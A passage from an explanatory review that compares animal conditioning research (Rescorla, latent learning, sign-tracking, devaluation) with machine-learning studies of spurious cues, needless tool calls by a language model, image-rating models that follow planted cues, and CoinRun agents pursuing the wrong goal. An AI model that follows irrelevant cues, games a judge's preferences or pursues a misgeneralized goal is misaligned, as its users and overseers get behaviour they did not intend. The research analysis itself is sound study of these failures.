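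| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |
| Notebook header | 5.3% / 1.8% | 1.3% / 0.8% |
| Code tag | 1.3% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Script line | 0.9% / 0.5% | 0.3% / 0.0% |

The web-index line caused the largest increase, 39.2 points on GSM8K. In models trained without any cue, adding the search cues at test time raised the search rate by less than 2 points, so the effect came from training. The programming cues, included to control for the cue's meaning, accompanied factual questions just as reliably but raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

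When programming cues accompanied the mathematical questions instead, they had little effect on the use of Python for factual questions. The script line produced the largest increase, 5.2 points, but it also added 4.1 points in a model trained without cues.

With the web-index line, the model searched on two fifths of GSM8K questions, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the line. A developer who checked only final answers would probably have missed the needless searches. Since the model was still trying to answer the question, this is a habit of using a tool where it isn't needed, not goal misgeneralization in the full sense.

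Each run used a single random seed and lasted only 30 training steps, enough to show the model each question about twice. All three search cues made the model search more on both sets of questions, so the effect is fairly convincing, but its size could easily change with another seed.

### A threshold in the correlation

Yang and colleagues also weakened the link between the answer-tag instruction and factual questions by adding the instruction to some mathematical questions. In this table, ΔP is the probability that a question is factual when it carries the instruction minus the probability when it doesn't, assuming that half of all questions carried the instruction at every level.

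| Share of cued questions that were factual | ΔP | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The model trained at 50% resembles Rescorla's rats with random shocks. The cue appeared with about 250 factual questions, but it carried no information about the question and had almost no effect. Contiguity alone also can't explain the drop in the effect between 80% and 70%, because the number of factual questions with the cue fell only from 400 to 350. Someone who knew Rescorla's results could have predicted that the effect would shrink as contingency fell.

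Rescorla's results would not lead us to expect the cue's effect to vanish at a ΔP of 0.4, since a difference of 0.1 was enough to frighten his rats. But his rats had no better signal than the tone, whereas the model could always tell from the question whether it was factual or mathematical, so relative validity is a closer match. Murphy (1999), in *Relative contingency learning in Pavlovian conditioning*, trained rats with one cue that had a ΔP of 0.5 or 0 and another with a ΔP of 1 or 0. He found that responding to a moderately predictive cue depended on how its contingency compared with that of a perfect predictor.

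The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a more detailed prediction. Suppose factual content, mathematical content and the added cue are equally salient, αβ is 0.1, and λ is 100 for factual questions, where searching is rewarded, and zero for mathematical ones. The cue's average strength would then change as follows.

| Questions seen | 100% factual | 90% factual | 80% factual | 70% factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
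| 40 | 49 | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| 400 | 50 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

When the correlation is perfect, the cue keeps half the strength indefinitely. At any lower correlation, the content of the question is the better predictor and eventually ends up with all of the strength. So the rule correctly predicts that the cue will have the most influence at 100%, but it predicts a smooth decline below that, without a sudden drop between 80% and 70%.

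The apparent threshold could also be due to chance differences between seeds. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) trained models of human preferences on small gridworld tasks with misleading correlations, using five seeds for each method. A method's performance depended mainly on how many of its seeds learned the misleading feature. If learning the cue is similarly all-or-nothing in the tool-use experiment, six runs with one seed each can't locate a threshold. Repeating each level with ten seeds would show whether the effect weakens in every run or occurs in fewer of them.

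### Relevance or salience

Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue has a much stronger effect when its meaning fits the tool. This resembles Garcia and Koelling's result, but Garcia and Koelling's argument depended on pairing each of two cues with each of two outcomes. The four combinations in the tool-use study are shown below.

| Tool that suited the cued questions | Extra use caused by search cues | Extra use caused by programming cues |
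|---|---|---|
| Web search | 7.7 to 39.2 points | 0.0 to 3.5 points |
| Python | −1.2 to 2.2 | −0.3 to 5.2 |

Only one combination produced a large effect. The rat experiment showed that the light and noise could control behaviour when a shock followed. No condition here shows that the programming cues can control this model's behaviour, so they may be less salient to it. To rule this out, researchers would need a task on which the model learns to use Python well. If programming cues then triggered Python calls and search cues did not, relevance would be the better explanation.

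Relevance is still a reasonable guess, and the researchers chose the cues for their meaning before they saw the results, so the animal finding could have predicted the direction of the difference. The model's sense of relevance would have a different origin from a rat's, since the model would have to learn from its pre-training text that a web index is related to searching. That knowledge alone was not enough to make the cue trigger searches, because the untrained model searched on at most 0.4% of mathematical questions with or without the cue.

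### Why the model learned a redundant cue

The content of each question was enough to identify the right tool, so a model that already chose tools by content should have shown blocking. Apparently the model had not yet learned to do this. Its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, which suggests that it was still learning to use the search tool when it encountered the cue. It therefore learned about the cue and the content together, as in an overshadowing experiment, and could come to rely partly on the cue.

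The reward also did little to discourage the habit. When the correlation was perfect, the cue never appeared on a mathematical question in training, so following it never led to a mistake. At lower correlations, the model could search needlessly and still earn the full reward for a correct answer. GRPO gives equal advantages to two correct answers to the same question, even if only one involved a search. The model therefore received no evidence against the connection comparable to what a rat gets when it hears the tone without a shock.

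It is less clear why this happened only with the search tool. The model's accuracy on held-out DeepMath questions stayed between 45% and 50% throughout training, and Yang and colleagues infer that a model has to become competent with a tool before a cue can trigger its use. They warn that agents may become more vulnerable to such cues as they improve.

The animal theory suggests a different interpretation, in which a cue gains influence from whatever the learner learns while the cue is present. If the model learned little about when using Python is rewarded, the cue could gain little influence. A model that was already competent before the cue appeared should then be less susceptible to it, because it has less left to learn. Researchers could test this by first training a model to search well on factual questions without a cue, then adding the cue and continuing the training. The cue should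 gain a strong influence if competence makes models vulnerable, but little if blocking occurs. The existing results can't be used to distinguish between the two interpretations, because they compare only two tools and the tasks differ in many other ways.

### Rewarding each decision

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary tool call. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged each call from the question, the tool and the input the model had given the tool. The researchers prompted it to count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. After this training, the model searched on no more than 0.3% of mathematical questions, with or without the cue. Its accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index line was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% after training without the penalty.

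It is uncertain how the penalty achieved this. The cue still never accompanied mathematical questions in training, so the model could not have learned directly to ignore it there. The judge may have marked some searches on factual questions as unnecessary, since a competent model would know some of the answers. The cue would then no longer have reliably indicated that searching was worthwhile. Alternatively, the penalty may have made the model reluctant to search at all. The reported results for these models fit both explanations because they cover only mathematics, where never searching is a good policy. Measuring how often the model still searches on factual questions, and how many it answers correctly, would help to distinguish between them.

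The method also depends on the judge. For example, if GPT-5 Nano tended to approve calls with technical-sounding wording, that wording would become a new correlate of reward.

### Reversing the cue in image-quality models

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, tested irrelevant cues in a different task and included a control much like Rescorla's. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, to rate the quality of pictures from 1 to 5, rewarding ratings close to the average human rating. Each prompt also contained one of two versions of a text cue. In correlated training, one version appeared with good images and the other with bad images about 90% of the time. In control training, the researchers shuffled the cues across the images, so the model saw them just as often but they did not predict image quality.

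The next table shows the rank correlation between human ratings and those of the models with correlated training, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how much the average rating of the same image rose when the researchers replaced the "bad" version of the cue with the "good" one.

| Cue | Cue as in training | Cue reversed | No cue | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.108 |
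| Good or bad image source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 1.360 |
| Suggested rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 1.372 |
| Neutral sentence, eight times or once | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.587 |

The control models scored between 0.814 and 0.825 in every condition. The models trained with the correlated cue scored higher than the controls when the cue appeared as it had in training and lower when it was reversed, so their advantage came from the cue, not from judging quality better.

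In the tool-use experiment, the effect of the cue fell by almost half on DeepMath when the correlation dropped from 100% to 90%. In the image experiment, a 90% correlation was enough for two of the cues to outweigh the image. Relative validity may explain the difference. A question's content always shows whether it is factual or mathematical, but the image gave the model only an imperfect guide to the human rating, so the cue added useful information.

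The two cues that described quality had the largest effects, as expected if relevance matters. The model already followed them before this training, when they changed its ratings by 0.235 (image source) and 0.820 (suggested rating). Control training reduced both effects to less than 0.01, while correlated training raised them above 1.3. Contingency could therefore strengthen or nearly erase an association the model already had. Something besides meaning also mattered, because the repeated sentence had more than five times the effect of the letter, although neither describes quality. A long block of text may be more salient than a single letter.

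The scores without a cue give some evidence of overshadowing. The models trained with informative source descriptions and suggested ratings scored 0.781 and 0.760, while their controls scored 0.821 and 0.820. The unfamiliar prompt can't explain the difference, because the controls had also trained with a cue and their scores didn't fall when it was removed. The informative cues seem to have reduced what the models learned about the images. Li and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, but the four controls differed by no more than 0.005 without a cue, so the deficits of 0.040 and 0.060 are less likely to be due to chance.

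## Latent learning: what is learned without reward

In most of the experiments so far, researchers took poor performance as a sign of poor learning. Experiments with rats in mazes around 1930 showed that this inference can be wrong. A rat that explores a maze without food can learn the way through but show little sign of it until food appears. Psychologists call this latent learning. If AI agents learn in the same way, an agent that ignores the intended goal may already know how to reach it, and a few well-placed rewards might be enough to redirect it.

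### Rats in a maze without food

Blodgett published the first well-known experiment on latent learning in 1929. According to *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a critical review of this research, one group of hungry rats found food in a box at the end of the maze and learned the route at the usual pace. Another group found the box empty, and on the seventh day these rats still entered as many blind alleys as on the first. Blodgett then put food in the box, and almost at once they made nearly as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start.

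In 1930, the American psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleague Honzik compared three groups of hungry rats that ran a maze once a day. The first group found food every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows the third group performing as well as the first from day 12 on. After one reward, these rats therefore matched rats that had received eleven. The rats that never found food also improved, but Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes their progress over 17 days as slight.

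According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, the stimulus-response theories that dominated psychology at the time held that experience gradually strengthens the connections between what an animal senses and how it responds. If reward is what strengthens these connections, the third group should have improved as slowly after day 11 as the first group did at the beginning. Tolman concluded that the rats had already formed a "cognitive map" of the maze but had no reason to use it until there was food.

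### Hidden rewards and failed replications

Reinforcement theorists replied that a maze without food can still be rewarding. MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze for two days with no food or water in it. The rats then tended to avoid the blind alleys, which the researchers attributed to the relief of escaping a dead end. Leaving the maze might also be a reward, since experimenters usually lifted the rat out at the food box. Buxton avoided this problem in 1940 by putting rats in and taking them out at various points, and they still showed latent learning.

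A slight preference for the correct path could also explain the sudden drop in errors. Philip Jensen's *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) summarizes an account by Meehl and MacCorquodale in which food adds a drive that multiplies the strength of existing habits. Suppose the correct turn has a strength of 0.6 and the wrong turn 0.5, and the probability of a correct turn is a logistic function of the difference in strength times the drive. With a drive of 1, the rat turns correctly 52% of the time. With a drive of 20, it does so 88% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about the turns. Like Tolman's account, this one separates learning from performance, but it doesn't require the rat to have a map of the maze.

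Philip Jensen favoured a different explanation, in which rats tire of the cues in a dead end while briefly confined there, and so learn to avoid it without a reward or a map. He tested this in three experiments, in which rats explored a maze for six hours over two days and then ran 16 trials with food. Rats that explored a maze with dead ends did better than control rats that had spent the time in a smaller maze. Exploring a maze without dead ends gave no advantage, even if the test included some. He concluded that the rats had mainly learned to avoid dead ends, and that neither reinforcement nor a cognitive map could explain all three results. A rat with a map of the correct path should have benefited even from exploring a maze without dead ends, but the first two experiments had only 21 rats each, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

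Croake lists several successful attempts to repeat Blodgett's experiment and two failures. The failures might have happened because the experimenters used dry food instead of Blodgett's wet mash. Results varied more when rats explored a maze containing food and water that they did not yet need. Spence and Lippitt found that such rats went to the correct side when they first became hungry or thirsty, but could not switch sides when their need changed the next day.

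Croake concluded that latent learning is real, because it appears in carefully controlled experiments, but the dispute did not end in a clear victory for Tolman. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticized the persistent claims that these experiments proved reinforcement unnecessary and that only a cognitive map could explain them. Tolman also had separate evidence that rats can use a map to find shortcuts, but *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of 46 replication attempts, found that only a few reproduced the main result. The distinction between learning and performance has lasted, and Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* credits Tolman and Honzik with discovering it.

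### How one reward can change a whole route

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of this distinction. *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia* (Nour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts model-free agents, which store how well each action has paid off in each situation, with model-based agents, which learn where each action leads and where the rewards are. A model-based agent can learn where actions lead without any reward.

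A related method, the successor representation, makes the separation especially clear. The learner estimates M(s, s′), which is how often it can expect to visit place s′ after place s, with later visits counting for less. It separately estimates the reward R(s′) at each place. The value of being at s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where the sum runs over all places s′. Before the rat finds food, R is zero everywhere, so every path has a value of zero, however accurate M is. When food appears, R changes at one place and V changes at once everywhere that leads there. If the start is 14 steps from the food and each step discounts the future by a tenth, its value jumps from 0 to 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23, after a single reward.

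A model-free learner that uses the one-step temporal-difference rule needs much longer. The first reward raises the value only of the last place before the food, and the change then spreads back one step per trial, so it reaches the start on trial 14. (Many modern agents spread credit over several steps at once, which is faster.)

M also depends on how the animal moved while exploring. This could explain why different kinds of exposure to a maze had different effects on how rats later learned to find a reward there, as *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes.

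### Exposure that slows learning

Exposure without reward can also slow learning. In 1959, Lubow and Moore repeatedly presented a cue to sheep and goats without any consequence, then paired it with a shock. The animals learned about it more slowly than about a new cue, an effect known as latent inhibition. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't explain this, because the prediction error is zero when the animal expects nothing and nothing happens. In the revised Pearce–Hall model, the animal's attention to the cue fades with each uneventful exposure. If each exposure removes a tenth of the remaining attention, ten exposures leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the animal learns only about a third as much from the first pairing with a shock as it would with a new cue.

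Latent learning concerns where things are and how to reach them, whereas latent inhibition concerns whether a cue signals anything that matters. The two effects therefore lead to different predictions about an agent that plays CoinRun before any reward is available.

| Levels before reward begins | Latent learning predicts | Latent inhibition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No coins | Faster mastery of the levels once reward begins | More learning about the coin, which is new, than about the familiar end wall |
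| Coins that do nothing | Faster mastery, and an ability to reach coins anywhere | Slow learning about both the coin and the wall, so the coin has no advantage |

A simple policy-gradient agent should show neither effect, because without reward it has no advantages to learn from. An agent that also learns to reconstruct what it sees might represent coins better and so learn about them faster, which is the opposite of latent inhibition. Langosco and colleagues' agents received reward from the start of training, so their results don't test any of these predictions.

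### Language models trained on their own answers

Tolman and Honzik's result sets a standard for latent learning in machines. The learner must acquire knowledge without reward, show little of it until rewards begin, and then use it after very few rewards. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report that language models do something similar. They trained six models on mathematics, first without checking any answers and then with rewards for correct ones. They rewarded other copies throughout. These are the average scores on six sets of test problems.

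| Model | Before training | After unrewarded phase | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded phase, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Training in two phases gave the best average for every model, but it beat training with rewards throughout by only 0.4 to 3.1 points. Two of the test sets have 30 and 40 problems, and five extra correct answers on these account for 2.5 of the 3.1 points that Qwen 1.5B gained. The paper also lists 500 steps for each kind of training, so the two-phase models may have trained for longer.

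The first phase was not unrewarded in the usual sense. Without rewards, GRPO's advantages would all be zero, but Xiong and colleagues set every advantage to 1, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it has just written. As in the pigeon model, this alone produces no change on average. However, the objective in the paper also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, |o|. If we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, the average update is then the gradient of

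E[1/|o|]

which favours shorter answers. Shorter answers could raise a model's score if it would otherwise ramble past the length limit. On GSM8K, for example, Llama 8B rose from 23.0% to 64.4% in the first phase, while rewards throughout took it to 88.5%. It may have been able to solve many of these problems from the start but failed to present its answers properly. Comparing the lengths of its answers before and after this phase would help to test this explanation.

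The paper also proves that the first phase can't lower the model's expected performance below the reference model's. But the proof assumes that the words to which the model now gives a higher probability than the reference model does are the better ones, which is much of what needs explaining. In tests of finding items on a computer screen, the phase raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 62.2% to 71.8%, while a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78.4% to 77.3%.

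The mathematics results don't meet Tolman's standard for latent learning. Latent learning should stay mostly hidden until reward is introduced, but the models' scores rose by 2.4 to 12.9 points before any reward. Their final scores also can't show how quickly they improved once rewards began. The models had no new environment to explore either, since they saw only the questions and their own answers. The gains look more like those from random reward, which can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't use.

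### Facts that a model can recall but not use

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks usually fail to learn in this way. They trained a small language model on 20,000 made-up facts that related one thing to another, such as "X contains Y", and on the reverse of all but 200 of these facts. The model could recall the original facts and reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt, but it scored close to zero when it had to produce the 200 missing reversals from memory. Another model could recite the definition of a code but couldn't use the entries it had never practised with.

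Their maze experiment is closer to Tolman's. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agent was told to find one of them while seeing only the 5 × 5 squares around it. In training, 15 objects in each maze served as targets. The agent often passed the other five but never had to find them there. Some agents learned by reinforcement and others by imitating the best route. Both kinds were much worse at finding the five untrained objects than at finding familiar targets from new starting points. The reinforcement-learning agents had also learned to reconstruct what they saw, so their training encouraged them to represent every object they passed.

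The researchers then gave the learners access to relevant past episodes. This solved the reversal and code problems and helped agents find the untrained objects, although they still found familiar targets far more often. Because the researchers selected the episodes, the result shows what memory could achieve if a learner always recalled the right experience. The models also had to learn how to use these memories. If their training never included a fact and its reverse in the same text, retrieval raised their score on the missing reversals to only about 12%.

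The agents without retrieval fall short of Tolman's standard because they could not make good use of what they had passed when it became relevant. But their test was harder than the rats' in one respect, because they received only an instruction, whereas Tolman and Honzik's third group found food once before its performance matched the first group's. A closer comparison would reward an agent once or twice for reaching an untrained object and see whether it learned the route faster than an agent new to the maze. The agents with retrieval come closer to Tolman's standard, but only with the researchers' help.

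### Agents that rehearse what they have seen

Dyna, an algorithm that Sutton proposed in 1990, stores the result of each move and rehearses these results to improve its estimates of value. Trappe (2026), in *Phasor Agents*, tested a version called Dyna-Q in a small gridworld. Agents explored for 80 episodes without any external reward, and then a goal appeared. Before any rewarded trial, Dyna-Q reached the goal 65.8% of the time. Trappe's own design, which stores what it learns in a network of simulated oscillators, reached it 39.4% of the time with rehearsal and 6.5% without it.

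These agents come closest to meeting Tolman's standard, since they learned the layout before the goal existed and used it immediately. The old objection about hidden rewards applies here, because the agents received curiosity signals and a small penalty for each step. But these signals can't be the whole explanation, because scrambling the associations in Trappe's network reduced its success rate to 3.9%. The agents presumably had information about where the goal was, whereas Tolman's rats had to find the food themselves.

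Dyna-Q's success is not very surprising, because it is designed to keep knowledge of the environment separate from knowledge of reward. The experiment shows that this separation is enough to produce latent learning, but not that an ordinary network trained on reward will develop a similar separation by itself.

### Redirecting an agent with the wrong goal

The formula V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′) may explain how an agent can stay skilled while pursuing the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the agent learned to get past obstacles in every training level, which improves M, but no level showed whether the coin or the end of the level had the high R. Langosco and colleagues showed that such an agent can get around very well while heading for the wrong place, but they did not test whether its network stores knowledge of how to get around separately from knowledge of where to go.

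The formula also allows an agent to represent where the intended goal is without going there, if it assigns that place little reward. For example, the maze network tracks the cheese but often goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. This was not latent learning in Tolman's sense, because finding the cheese earned a reward throughout training. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may learn much less about an object that never mattered.

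If knowledge and goals are separate, a little corrective reward should be enough. Suppose that an agent assigns a reward of 1 to the end of the level and 0 to the coin, and corrects three tenths of its error each time it reaches either. Suppose also that it reaches both in every level with a displaced coin. After n such levels its estimates are

coin: 1 − 0.7ⁿ

end: 0.7ⁿ

After two levels, the coin stands at 0.51 and the end at 0.49, so the agent should start to prefer the coin when both are equally far away. The number of levels needed depends on the learning rate, but the change should apply immediately to every level, including new ones. If the goal is instead tied to many separate habits, the agent should improve gradually, and mainly in levels similar to those where it was corrected.

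In one experiment, a brief experience did redirect behaviour in this way. Tolman and Gleitman trained rats in a maze with food in two different boxes. They then took the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and shocked it in the other. Back in the maze, 22 of 25 rats avoided the path to the box where they had been shocked, although nothing bad had ever happened to them on that path.

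An agent may be harder to redirect than a rat that has explored without reward. Blodgett's rats had no competing goal and wandered until they found the food. An agent that heads straight for its old goal may, as in the cheese mazes, rarely receive the reward that would correct it. One of Kamin's experiments also raises doubts about how easily an agent could be redirected. After teaching rats that a noise signalled a shock, he gave the shock only when a light accompanied the noise, but the rats showed no sign of learning the difference over 16 mixed trials.

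The CoinRun experiments don't show whether a small correction would work, because the researchers mixed displaced coins into training instead of correcting agents that had already learned the wrong goal. The answer also affects whether the agents' behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that a little further tuning would get the system to do the intended task. An agent that needed almost as much training as a new one would not meet that requirement, even if it was skilled at reaching the wrong place.

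## Pursuing the signal or the reward: sign-tracking and devaluation tests

Overshadowing and blocking experiments show which cue an animal or an agent has learned about, but not what it is pursuing when it follows that cue. An agent that runs to the place where the coin used to be might expect to find the coin there, might have come to value the place itself, or might run there out of habit. The best-known way psychologists distinguish these possibilities in animals is to make the reward worthless after training and see whether the animal still works for it.

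### Pigeons that peck at a light

In 1968, Brown and Jenkins put pigeons in a box where a small disc, called a key, lit up just before a feeder below it delivered grain. The grain came whatever the bird did. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the lit key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists call this autoshaping because the birds began pecking without the step-by-step training, or shaping, that experimenters normally used.

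Accidental reward can't explain a bird's first peck, since food can strengthen pecking only after the bird has pecked. Brown and Jenkins found that first pecks came more readily when the light preceded the food than when it followed the food or came separately. Terrace, Gibbon and colleagues, in *Temporal factors influencing the acquisition and maintenance of an autoshaped keypeck*, found that birds needed fewer trials to learn to peck when the lights came further apart. Cue competition could explain this, because longer gaps give the bird more time in the box without food, so the box competes less with the light as a signal for food.

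In 1969, Williams and Williams gave birds grain after a six-second light only if they did not peck the light, an arrangement known as omission training. All ten birds trained this way from the start began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds, which had previously earned food by pecking, slowed down only slightly and continued for over 1,000 trials.

In that experiment, a peck also turned off the light, which might have been rewarding in itself. Schwartz therefore left the light on after a peck in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, and the pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key that cancelled food when pecked with a white key that had no effect on food. The birds were sensitive to the difference but did not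 stop pecking. *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) used one key colour to signal food and another to signal a shock. The pigeons pecked when this cancelled the food, but not when it would have cancelled the shock. Their pecking seems to have depended more on what the light signalled than on what pecking achieved.

### Animals that would not give up their tokens

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for exhibits and advertisements, had similar trouble with tokens. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe a raccoon that learned to put a coin in a metal box for food. When they required two coins, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food.

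Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", but after some weeks or months they started dropping the coins, pushing them along with their snouts and tossing them in the air. A pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help. Chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide, but about 20% of them dragged capsules into the cage instead and pounded them on the floor.

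The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the animals had begun to treat the tokens much as their species treats food. Their report consists of selected examples without control groups, so it doesn't show how common the problem was among the more than 6,000 animals they had trained. The failure differs from the one in CoinRun because the pigs went wrong and lost food while the rules stayed the same, whereas the CoinRun agents lost no reward until the coin moved.

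### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the food

Animals differ in how strongly a signal attracts them. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, studied two lines of rats bred for 20 generations for high or low activity in a new environment. A lever appeared at some distance from the food tray for eight seconds before each delivery of food. The ten rats from the more active line came to approach and handle the lever (sign-tracking), while the ten from the less active line went to the tray and waited (goal-tracking). Both lines learned at the same rate, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for both.

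The researchers then tested whether the rats would work just to see the lever. When a rat poked its nose into one hole, the lever appeared briefly, without food. Both lines poked this hole more than control rats for which the lever had not predicted food, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers (p = 0.04). A signal that can reward new behaviour is called a conditioned reinforcer. Two animals can therefore expect food equally when they see a signal but differ in how hard they will work for the signal itself.

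Sign-trackers and goal-trackers also differed in how they used dopamine, a chemical that many neuroscientists think carries the prediction error. During training, dopamine release shifted from the food to the lever in sign-trackers, as a prediction error should, but not in goal-trackers. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented sign-trackers from learning their response, but goal-trackers that had trained under the drug performed normally without it. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, presents the difference in release as a challenge to the view that dopamine only encodes prediction errors. However, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* found that one type of dopamine receptor was necessary for learning both responses. The equation that animal learning shares with AI training may describe sign-trackers better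 than goal-trackers.

AI agents that have a critic also have a form of conditioned reinforcement. Suppose that the critic gives a value of 0.8 to touching the end wall and 0.3 to the position just before it, and that the discount is 0.9. If the agent reaches the wall and receives no reward, the temporal-difference error is

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42

The error is positive, so training makes the last action more likely even though it brought no reward. The critic in CoinRun gave its highest predictions at the wall, so the wall could have acted as a conditioned reinforcer during training. The effect should fade if the coin stops appearing there, because the critic will correct its prediction. Language models trained with GRPO lack this mechanism because they have no critic.

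### Making the reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson published the first devaluation test of this kind in 1981. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then paired eating the pellets with an illness-inducing injection for some rats, while other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had received the pairing pressed less than the others.

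The lever produced no pellets during this test. If it had, even a rat that pressed out of habit could have learned to stop, because something unpleasant would have followed each press. Without pellets, the rats could have pressed less only because they had learned that the lever produced pellets and no longer wanted them. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends in this way on what the animal has learned about the outcome and whether it wants it, and a habit if the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

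Goal-directed actions can turn into habits. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), which applies these ideas to artificial agents, notes that responses often become insensitive to devaluation after extensive training. The CoinRun agents trained for 200 million steps, so the analogy suggests they should have strong habits. But extensive training can only turn an action into a habit if the action was goal-directed to begin with, and nobody has shown that the agents' running ever was.

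Balleine and colleagues also found that the result can depend on which part of a behaviour the experimenter measures. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half received the injection immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

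In another experiment, all the rats became ill after drinking the sugar water, and half of them then tasted it again before the test. Tasting it again made the rats perform the first action less often but had no further effect on the final one. The rats apparently had to experience the sugar's new value before it could influence an action so far from the reward. A researcher who tested only an agent's first steps, or only its last few, might reach the wrong conclusion for the same reason.

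The effect of devaluation on sign-tracking is less certain. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* cites three studies in which sign-trackers were less sensitive to devaluation than goal-trackers, and a later study that disputes this.

### Model-free and model-based control

Reinforcement learning offers a simple account of the difference between habits and goal-directed actions. A model-free learner stores a single value for pressing the lever, while a model-based learner works it out from what pressing produces:

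Q(press) = P(pellet | press) × R(pellet)

Suppose every press has earned a pellet worth 1, so both learners value pressing at 1. Illness then lowers R(pellet) to 0. The model-based learner's value for pressing drops to 0 before it presses again, but the model-free learner's stays at 1 because no press has yet had a bad result.

The model-free learner will also gradually stop pressing during the test, because pressing no longer earns anything. If it corrects a tenth of its error after each press, the value it assigns to pressing falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of its starting level after ten presses. But the same decline would occur if the pellets had kept their value. The evidence for goal-directed action is therefore the difference between the devalued group and its control, especially at the start of the test.

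A learner can pass this test without a full model of the world. One that uses the successor representation also adjusts at once when a reward loses its value. It would do worse if someone blocked the usual route, because its stored expectations of which places it will visit would be out of date.

Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, combined the two kinds of control to explain why pigeons keep pecking when it costs them food. In their model, a model-based system learns that pecking cancels the food. A model-free system learns a value for each feature of the environment, such as the light, and favours actions directed at valuable features. The model scores each action as

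score = (1 − ω) × advantage + ω × value of the feature

where ω is the weight of the model-free system. Holding back from the light receives no bonus for the light's value.

A simplified version shows what this implies. If the food is worth 1, pecking has an advantage of −1 and holding back has an advantage of 0. A bird that pecks on a share p of trials gets food on the rest, so the light's value settles at 1 − p. The score for pecking is then

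ω(1 − p) − (1 − ω)

If the bird pecks more whenever this is positive and less whenever it is negative, it settles at p = 2 − 1/ω. A bird with ω = 0.9 pecks on 89% of trials, one with ω = 0.7 pecks on 57%, and one with ω at or below 0.5 stops pecking.

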